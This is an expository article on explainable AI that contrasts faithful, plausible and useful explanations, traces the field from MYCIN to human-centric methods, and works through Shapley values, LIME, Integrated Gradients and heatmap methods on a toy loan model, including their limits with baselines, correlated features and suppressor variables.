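# Explainable AI: From Feature Attribution to Human-Centric Explanation

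## What it means to explain an AI model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making a model's behaviour understandable to people. A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a loan application into a credit score, a photograph into the label "cat", or a question into a paragraph of text. The pieces of the input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word, are its features. Engineers choose the general form of the function, but they do not specify how it should treat each case. Instead, training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

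Nobody ever states the rule by which a trained model works. The rule exists only as the model's parameters, and reading them seldom helps, even when they are public. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced a language model, a program that writes text, with 675 billion parameters that anyone may download. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the model prefers one answer to another.

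The difficulty already shows in a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a lender's model has one feature, x, the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, and computes

score = 2 · max(0, x − 3) − 3 · max(0, x − 5)

where "max(0, …)" means that a negative result counts as zero. Many neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, chain together vast numbers of steps like these. An applicant earning $40,000 scores 2 · 1 − 0 = 2. An applicant earning $70,000 scores 2 · 4 − 3 · 2 = 2 as well. Yet another $5,000 a year would lift the first applicant to 3 and drop the second to 1.5. Neither the 2 nor the −3 in the formula tells anyone what income does, because that depends on how much the applicant already earns. With one feature and four parameters a patient reader can draw the graph. With billions of parameters and features that affect one another, drawing it is out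 of the question.

A local explanation accounts for one output of a model, while a global explanation covers the whole model. For a model that scores applicants, a global explanation might be that the score rises with income between $30,000 and $50,000 and falls above that. "More income would raise the score" is a local explanation, which is true for an applicant within that range but false for one above it. Either kind is post-hoc if someone computes it for a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming without evidence that a model is readable in this way. Some researchers had treated attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later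 work cast doubt on this.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation of an AI model can be faithful, plausible or useful, and it can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, or how convincing it seems to people. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds usefulness, or whether the explanation helps its recipient do what they set out to do, such as decide when to rely on the model.

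Plausibility alone is easy to produce. A developer can train a second program to write a reason beside each of a model's outputs, using reasons that people wrote for similar cases. Its text will resemble what people write, but it need not describe how the model computed the output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the model used that reason. They think a convincing reason that the model did not use may be the worst outcome in this case. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text together, points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way.

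The best examples of explanations that are faithful and nothing more come from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It applied rules supplied by medical experts and could print the rule it was using, such as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The printed rule is an exact record of what the program did, but William Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that it omits the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A student who has only the rule can follow it but has no way to judge it. The explanation for the order of MYCIN's questions was even less useful. If the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true reason was that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. That explanation is perfectly faithful,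 but it would neither persuade a medical student nor teach one anything.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong, so the highlights have no connection with the model's computation. Users still make better decisions with them, because highlighted punctuation looks absurd and leads them to reject the output. The example is far-fetched, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have the same effect. A trial in which people make better decisions with explanations therefore cannot show that the explanations are faithful. Asking people for their opinion cannot show this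 either, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation.

Tests of faithfulness have to rest on something else, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests in use:

- Two models that always give the same outputs work in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reached them in similar ways, so an explanation should not jump when the input and the output barely change.
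- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the output.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work very differently inside. For example, one program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Input features also don't always act independently. In "not bad", the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows.

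Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and over which inputs. For example, "more income raises the score" is entirely faithful to the lender's model for incomes between $30,000 and $50,000 but misleading elsewhere. Nobody has established a standard way to measure this degree of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models, found no agreed metric, and two years later Sun was still testing whether the existing metrics are reliable.

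### From expert systems to users

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and explanation was part of its design. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) describes how it worked. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule it was trying to apply: the stain, shape and oxygen needs of the bacterium were already known, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the grounds for any fact on the screen, which were sometimes only that the doctor had entered it. The designers also wanted the program to explain why it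 had *failed* to reach a certain decision, by finding the rules that would have led to that decision and reporting what had blocked them.

A replay of the program's steps was about as faithful as an explanation can be, but it did not satisfy doctors, even though they valued explanations highly. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field's literature, cites a ranking of fifteen abilities that a medical program should have, in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. The computer scientists Johanna Moore and William Swartout named such replays "recap as explanation" in 1988 and called the idea a myth. From the mid-1980s, a second generation of systems tried to model what the user already knew, take follow-up questions and teach. Clancey had built one of the early tutors, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules, and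 was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer thought that explaining a rule proved it correct, and described such explanations as "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader see why someone wrote the rule.

Research on explanation declined in the 1990s and revived after rule-based models had given way to models that learn from data, which had no rules to print as an explanation. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues and caught on through a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme aimed to produce models that people can explain and that still perform well, and to help users understand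 the systems they work with. The best-known methods of the decade, layer-wise relevance propagation (2015), LIME (2016), Grad-CAM (2017) and SHAP (2017), served the first goal. All four are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input feature, or each region of an image, a score for its contribution to an output.

Psychologists, philosophers and designers also took up the second goal. Psychologists brought the question of how people explain things to one another in ordinary life, on which Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences became the standard reference. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) trace the growth of "human-centered XAI" out of this work and want it to move on to conversation, since people now meet AI mostly by talking to it. The standard for a successful explanation changed too. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), an explanation is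 effective to the extent that its recipient finds it comprehensible and useful. Omar and AlAhmad (2026), in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, argue that an explanation succeeds only when people interpret and question it, whatever the algorithm discloses.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of what the users' side objects to. A system recommends a change of dose and supports it with attribution scores: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. The practitioner wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. Moore and Swartout made nearly the same complaint in 1988 about explanations that used rules. But the question has shifted from how the algorithm decided to why its recommendation makes sense, and a fluent program could answer the second question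 from a medical textbook without consulting the model. Meske and colleagues offer their approach as a complement to XAI and list faithfulness among the problems it raises. Their evidence, from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts and observation of the nurses at work, concerns what people want from an explanation and cannot show whether getting it would improve their decisions.

### The case for human-centric explanation

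*Advancing Explainable AI Toward Human-Like Intelligence* (Zhou and Jiang, 2024), a survey from Lancaster University, presents the history of the field as a progression of methods "ranging from feature-based to human-centric approaches". Between the two are methods that use concepts, which are properties people have a word for, such as "striped". A human-centric explanation is shaped by how people reason and what they need. For Zhou and Jiang, that means above all comparing a whole image or song with prototypes, typical examples that a person already knows, instead of breaking it into pixels or other features. They also hold that neuroscience and AI can each help explain the other.

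The same Lancaster group and co-authors restated the view in *XAI2Brain* (2026), which describes the field as undergoing "a progression from feature-level attribution toward concept-level and human-centered interpretability". This paper is more careful than the earlier one. It treats similarities between networks and brains as similarities of function and information, not biological structure, and acknowledges that there are still few tests of human-centric methods on varied groups of users. Like the earlier paper, it reviews other people's work and adds no experiment.

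The word "progression" fits the dates poorly. Zhou and Jiang cite a 2011 method for choosing prototypes that predates all four attribution methods above, and MYCIN's designers were working on "why not?" questions in the 1970s. The word makes more sense as a judgement that the later steps are better, which needs evidence about models and about people.

Both papers also discuss machine consciousness, AI that recognises or simulates emotion, and AI with a personality at length, but these topics are irrelevant to explanation. A system might detect that a rejected loan applicant is angry, reply warmly and keep a consistent personality for years, and the applicant would still not know why the model rejected the application. Even if the system were conscious, that alone would not reveal how it had computed the score. *XAI2Brain* does not assume that machines will become conscious.

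Without those passages, the case for human-centric explanation comes down to four premises.

1. Attribution scores show where in the input an output came from, not why the model produced it. Much depends here on "why", which can ask for the steps inside the model or for grounds that would justify the output to a doctor.
2. People explain by contrasts, concepts and cases. They explain why one thing happened and not another, they name properties, and they compare with examples they know. This is a claim about human beings, and the evidence for it comes mostly from outside AI.
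3. Explanations in those forms therefore serve people better. The "therefore" is weaker than it looks. People could find a familiar form more agreeable and decide no better with it, or accept a wrong output more readily because the reason sounded like one of their own.
4. Brain science helps to explain models, or to build models that are easier to explain. Techniques for studying neurons might work on artificial networks even if making a network more like a brain did nothing for the person trying to understand it.

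## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call feature attribution the predominant approach in XAI. The case for human-centric explanation starts from the premise that attribution scores show where an output came from but not why the model produced it. Zhou and Jiang think the scores work particularly poorly for models whose features affect one another. Judging the premise requires knowing exactly what the scores mean, which differs by method.

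A lender's model with two features is enough to show the differences. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, it computes

score = income − debt − income × debt / 100

and the lender grants a loan to anyone who scores at least 15. The last term makes the features interact: the more an applicant owes, the less each extra $1,000 of income adds. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 scores 30 − 20 − 6 = 4, and the lender refuses.

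Dividing up a score usually requires a baseline, a reference input to compare the applicant with. Here the baseline is a successful applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and scores 26. The refused applicant scores 22 points less, and feature attribution divides that −22 between the lower income and the higher debt.

### Shapley values and SHAP

One way to divide the gap is to turn the baseline applicant into the refused one, one feature at a time. Cutting income first lowers the score from 26 to 17, and then raising debt lowers it to 4, so income accounts for −9 and debt for −13. Raising debt first lowers the score from 26 to 12, and then cutting income lowers it to 4, so income accounts for −8 and debt for −14. Neither order is more justified than the other, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all orders, which gives −8.5 for income and −13.5 for debt.

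The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to share out the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. For a model, the features take the place of the employees. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

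φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, each set has a weight of one half.

The appeal of this formula is that Shapley proved it to be the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

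- Completeness: the scores add up to the gap between the output and the baseline's output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The loan example shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. The gap of −22 is the sum of −9 from changing income alone, −14 from changing debt alone, and +1 that appears only when both change. By the dummy and completeness axioms, the −9 goes entirely to income and the −14 entirely to debt. Symmetry splits the +1 equally, and additivity allows the parts to be summed, which gives −8.5 for income and −13.5 for debt. The equal split is a convention, since the two changes produce the extra point jointly rather than half each.

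Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain an output as a constant plus one score per feature. They proved that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other properties. The first is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

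Shapley's theorem covers how to divide a value function v among the inputs once someone has defined v, but v is not part of the model. A loan model that takes an income and a debt has no output for income alone. Someone has to choose what replaces the missing debt, and the axioms don't determine that choice.

A Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when a feature switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, taken over all the orders in which the features could switch. In the loan model, switching the debt moves the score by 14 or 13, depending on the order, so the debt's Shapley value is 13.5 even though no single switch moves the score by that amount.

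### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple one. It makes altered copies of the input by removing random parts, such as words from a text or patches of similar pixels from an image, and runs the complicated model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few parts to these outputs, with errors counting more on copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that sum are the parts' scores.

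For the loan, "removing" a feature can mean giving it the baseline's value, so there are only four cases, with scores of 4, 17, 12 and 26. Suppose the refused applicant has a weight of 1, the two cases with one feature changed have a weight of ½, and the case with both changed has ¼. The best fit is then

25.56 − 8.33 (if income is the applicant's) − 13.33 (if debt is the applicant's)

The coefficients sum to −21.67, not −22, and the fitted score for the refused applicant is 3.89, not 4. LIME does not guarantee completeness. It finds the short weighted sum that best approximates the model on inputs similar to this one, and the user chooses the weighting that defines similarity.

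Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that makes this procedure compute Shapley values, and they called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It gives infinite weight to the cases with nothing removed and with everything removed, which forces the sum to match both exactly. In the loan example, the fit must then pass through 4 and 26 and can only balance its errors on 17 and 12, so the coefficients become −8.5 and −13.5. Lundberg and Lee regarded LIME's own weights as rules of thumb that can break completeness or consistency. That objection matters only if the goal is to divide the total among the inputs, because a good local imitation of the model doesn't need to match a distant baseline.

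LIME has other limits, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no weighted sum will approximate it well. Removing patches cannot reveal that a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. The explanation can also vary with the random copies used to produce it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

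Even so, a rough imitation can expose flaws in a model that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

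### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Scoring features takes less computation in a neural network, because the procedure that trains it already computes gradients. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradient for income is 1 − debt/100 and the gradient for debt is −1 − income/100. For the refused applicant, these are 0.8 and −1.3, so another $1,000 of income would add 0.8 points and another $1,000 of debt would subtract 1.3.

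Multiplying each gradient by the difference from the baseline gives 0.8 × (−10) = −8 for income and −1.3 × 10 = −13 for debt. These sum to −21, one point short of the gap, because the calculation uses the slopes at the refused applicant all the way back to the baseline. The slope for income actually changes from 0.8 to 0.9 when debt falls to the baseline's $10,000.

The error can be far worse than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. For an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it produced the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

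IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, ∂f/∂xᵢ is its gradient for feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. From the successful applicant to the refused one, debt rises from 10 to 20, so the gradient for income falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.8. Its average is 0.85, which gives income a score of 0.85 × (−10) = −8.5. The gradient for debt goes from −1.4 to −1.3, which gives debt a score of −1.35 × 10 = −13.5. The scores must sum to the total change, −22, because they add up all the small changes along the path. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a finite number of points, usually 20 to 300. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum against the gap and adding points if they differ.

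Integrated Gradients thus measures how much of the gap builds up through each feature as all of them move together in a straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values come from moving the features one at a time. The results agree for the loan because its only interaction is a product of two features, which both methods split equally. They differ for the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line. Shapley values give each feature ½, since neither raises the minimum until the other has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, called the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

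Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Some methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, do this too. Two methods can therefore each be the only one to satisfy its own reasonable set of axioms and still give different scores for the same input.

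Both methods also satisfy implementation invariance, the condition that two models with identical outputs for every input must get identical scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies this condition on the grounds that the scores might otherwise carry information about the network's architecture. But that information is useful to anyone who wants to know how the model works inside. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients describe the function a model computes but not the steps it takes, so they give the same scores to the two programs that sum the numbers from 1 to n in different ways.

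Within that limit, attribution scores can still reveal flaws in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, and found that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This happened because a flaw in the network's design kept it from combining information about atoms and the bonds between them.

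### Heatmaps for images

A score for a single pixel means little to a person, so attribution methods for images present their results as heatmaps, which colour the parts that contributed most. Grad-CAM scores regions directly. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. Late in such a network, the activations form a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one internal feature appears in each region. According to the formulas collected in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score for a label, say "cat", with respect to every cell of a grid, and averages these gradients into one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the image's size.

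If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a region with activations of 4 and 3 scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and appears on the map. A region with activations of 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to zero, so the region stays blank. The map shows which regions contain the internal features that push towards "cat", but its values do not add up to the output, and setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the label.

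Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If a unit with a share of 4 received 6 from one unit and 2 from another, they get 3 and 1. The pixel scores therefore sum to the output, apart from small losses in versions that adjust the division to keep it stable. Several rules for dividing the shares are in use, and the heatmap shows how the chosen rule distributes the output over the pixels.

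Because the shares follow the network's wiring, this method can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, and they give the same output for every input. Yet for the input (3, 1), layer-wise relevance propagation gives the input features different scores in each network. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect, since chance could determine which of the two networks training produces.

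### Compared with what?

Nothing in the loan model makes the applicant with $40,000 and $10,000 the right baseline. The table shows the Shapley values for the same refusal against three baselines. Integrated Gradients gives the same values.

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10 | 26 | −8.5 | −13.5 | −22 |
| 20, 0 | 20 | +9 | −25 | −16 |
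| 0, 0 | 0 | +27 | −23 | +4 |

The applicant's income counts against the loan when compared with someone who earns $40,000, but in favour of it when compared with a successful applicant who earns $20,000 and owes nothing. All three rows are correct because each uses a different baseline. A score such as "income: −8.5" is therefore incomplete unless the report also gives the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But a black pixel equals this baseline, so it gets no credit, even if the object is a black cat. In a table of personal data, it is hard to say what an absence of signal would be, because setting income and debt to zero describes a particular kind of applicant.

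Scores measured against an all-zero baseline can even depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues use such a baseline to explain the output of a linear model for one man, based on his height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, his gender gets a score of zero. If men are coded as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every output stays the same, his gender gets a score of −10. Using the average person as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares him with somebody who is half male and half female.

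### Removing a feature when features are correlated

Most SHAP software averages over many people instead of using a single baseline, and there are two ways to do this. *Marginal* removal fills in the missing feature with values from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's other features. *Conditional* removal uses values only from people who share the applicant's remaining features. The two methods give the same results if the features are statistically independent.

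Income and debt are rarely independent. In an extreme case, half of all applicants might earn $40,000 and owe $10,000, while the other half earn $30,000 and owe $20,000. The average score is then 15, and the refused applicant's score of 4 is 11 below it.

Under marginal removal, if only the income of $30,000 is known, the score is the average over both debts, (17 + 4)/2 = 10.5. If only the debt of $20,000 is known, the score is (12 + 4)/2 = 8. The Shapley values are −4.25 for income and −6.75 for debt. Conditional removal accounts for the fact that everyone who earns $30,000 owes $20,000, so the income alone implies a score of 4, as does the debt alone. Each feature then has a Shapley value of −5.5.

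Each choice has a drawback. The marginal calculation used the scores 17 and 12, which belong to applicants who do not exist in this population. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem in a scatter plot of two correlated features, where marginal averaging evaluates the model at many points with little or no training data nearby. The model's output at those points may be a poor guide to how it treats real cases.

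Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that returns x₁ and a population in which x₂ always equals x₁, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above average. Conditional removal gives ¼ to each feature, because x₂ reveals x₁, while marginal removal gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because x₂ changes v even though it never changes the model's output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the general rule that an unused feature is guaranteed a zero score under marginal removal, but under conditional removal only if the features are independent.

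Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal is right in principle, because learning what an input does to a program's output requires setting that input and leaving the others alone, as in an experiment. They therefore consider it better than conditional removal, which Lundberg and Lee had used to define SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had used marginal removal only as a convenient approximation.

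Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes.

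The loan test's result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model with marginal removal, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures. The gene result is more informative because the target lay outside the model. The model used there was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and conditional removal restored credit to the ignored genes. When Chen and colleagues used a type of model that spreads its weight over such groups, the credit spread without conditional removal.

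Marginal scores better suit a refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's program did, while an auditor might want conditional scores. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from health-survey data, without giving it body mass index. Conditional removal still gave body mass index a score because it correlates with waist size and other features the model used. Conditional scores could similarly show that a lender's model is tracking a characteristic the lender deliberately left out.

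In practice, the software's default often determines how features are removed. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, default to marginal removal.

### What exact Shapley values cost

Explaining the loan decision took four runs of the model, one for each combination of the applicant's and the baseline's values. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features give 1,048,576 combinations, which Sarpong and Commey treat as about the practical limit. Thirty give more than a billion. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and its number of combinations has more than 3,000 digits. With marginal or conditional removal, each combination also requires averaging over many people or images.

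Some kinds of model allow shortcuts for computing Shapley values. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the average. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute exact values without listing every combination of features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such shortcuts depend on how one removes features. For linear models and for groups of trees that predict a number, exact baseline and marginal values can be computed in a manageable amount of time. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the population is an ordinary dataset, which means that no known method keeps the computing time manageable in the worst case.

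Marzouk and colleagues found that computing exact values for neural networks is intractable even with a single fixed baseline. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proved a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler model that passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve.

The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so users of SHAP on large models get estimates. One common approach samples random orders of the features and averages the changes; halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Kernel SHAP fits its weighted sum to a sample of the combinations, and Marzouk and colleagues point out that such approximations carry no formal guarantee. Integrated Gradients avoids the exponential growth because one gradient calculation covers all the features at once, and the number of points along the line from the baseline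 to the input does not have to grow with the number of pixels. LIME's running time depends mainly on how many altered copies of the input the user asks for and how long the model takes to run on each. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one output of an image network with LIME.

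## What attribution scores do not show

A refused applicant who reads "debt: −13.5" will probably conclude that owing less would have raised the score and that people with debts are worse borrowers. The number gives only debt's share of the gap between this applicant and a baseline, while the first conclusion is about the model and the second is about the world. The first happens to be true of the lender's model, where more debt always lowers the score. With other models, either conclusion can be false even when the attribution scores are exact.

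### Suppressor variables

A feature can receive a large attribution score even if it carries no information about the quantity being predicted. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y from two measurements: X2, which is unrelated to Y, and X1 = Y − X2. The best model is X1 + X2, which always equals Y. If Y is 1 and X2 is 3, then X1 is −2. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give X1 a score of −2 and X2 a score of +3, so the feature unrelated to Y gets the larger score.

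Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable. It predicts nothing by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then gets a score, and a doctor could wrongly infer that the disease is linked to age. Similarly, if an applicant's sex gets a high score in a hiring model, the score doesn't show an auditor whether the model is using sex to predict job performance or to remove sex-related variation from another feature.

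The problem first drew attention in brain imaging, where models called decoders infer from brain recordings what a person is doing, such as imagining a movement of the left or right hand. Researchers often read a decoder's weights as a map of where the relevant activity occurs, a practice that could lead a surgeon to cut the wrong tissue. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a sensor can get a large weight even if it picks up none of that activity. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get equally strong weights. In another example from the paper, one sensor's readings have a correlation of 0.83 with the condition being decoded, and the other's have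 a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

A decoder's weights describe how to extract a signal from the sensors, but the surgeon needs to know how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. For a linear model with one output, the 2013 paper replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the example of X1 + X2, the output is Y, so X2 gets zero and X1 gets a positive value. Brain researchers still use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it with a standard software toolbox, and newer methods extend it to some nonlinear models. However, the corrected values no longer describe what the model does, because a feature that the model does not use still gets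 a nonzero value if it correlates with the output.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the output of common methods in a similar two-feature problem. LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (with either marginal or conditional removal) all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do faithfulness tests that erase a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. Erasing a suppressor does make the predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly would pass these tests.

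Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found this distortion with many methods in simulations, but called its extent in real applications hard to estimate. Wilming and colleagues also don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target.

### Scores and "what if" questions

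The other conclusion, that changing a high-scoring feature would change the output, concerns only the model. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tests it on a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for the rest.

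For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the prediction of 1 depends only on her honours status and would stay the same if she changed her subject or home. Yet if every combination of features is equally common, her exact SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, +1/12 for the urban home and −1/2 for science.

Her honours status scores zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out when averaged. Among science students, the average prediction is 0.5, so adding her honours status raises it to 1. Among all students, the average is about 1.42, so adding her honours status lowers it to 1. If the model predicted 3 and 2 for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would have the largest score, even though the model would treat her exactly as before.

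*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, has this weakness. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem treats the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether a small increase in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The first hypothesis is that the output rises with income near this applicant, and the second is that it falls. The user has to choose between them from the attribution scores alone. The test's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user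 rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading attribution scores can guarantee a better result than guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. These add up to 1, which is the most that any reading of the scores can guarantee.

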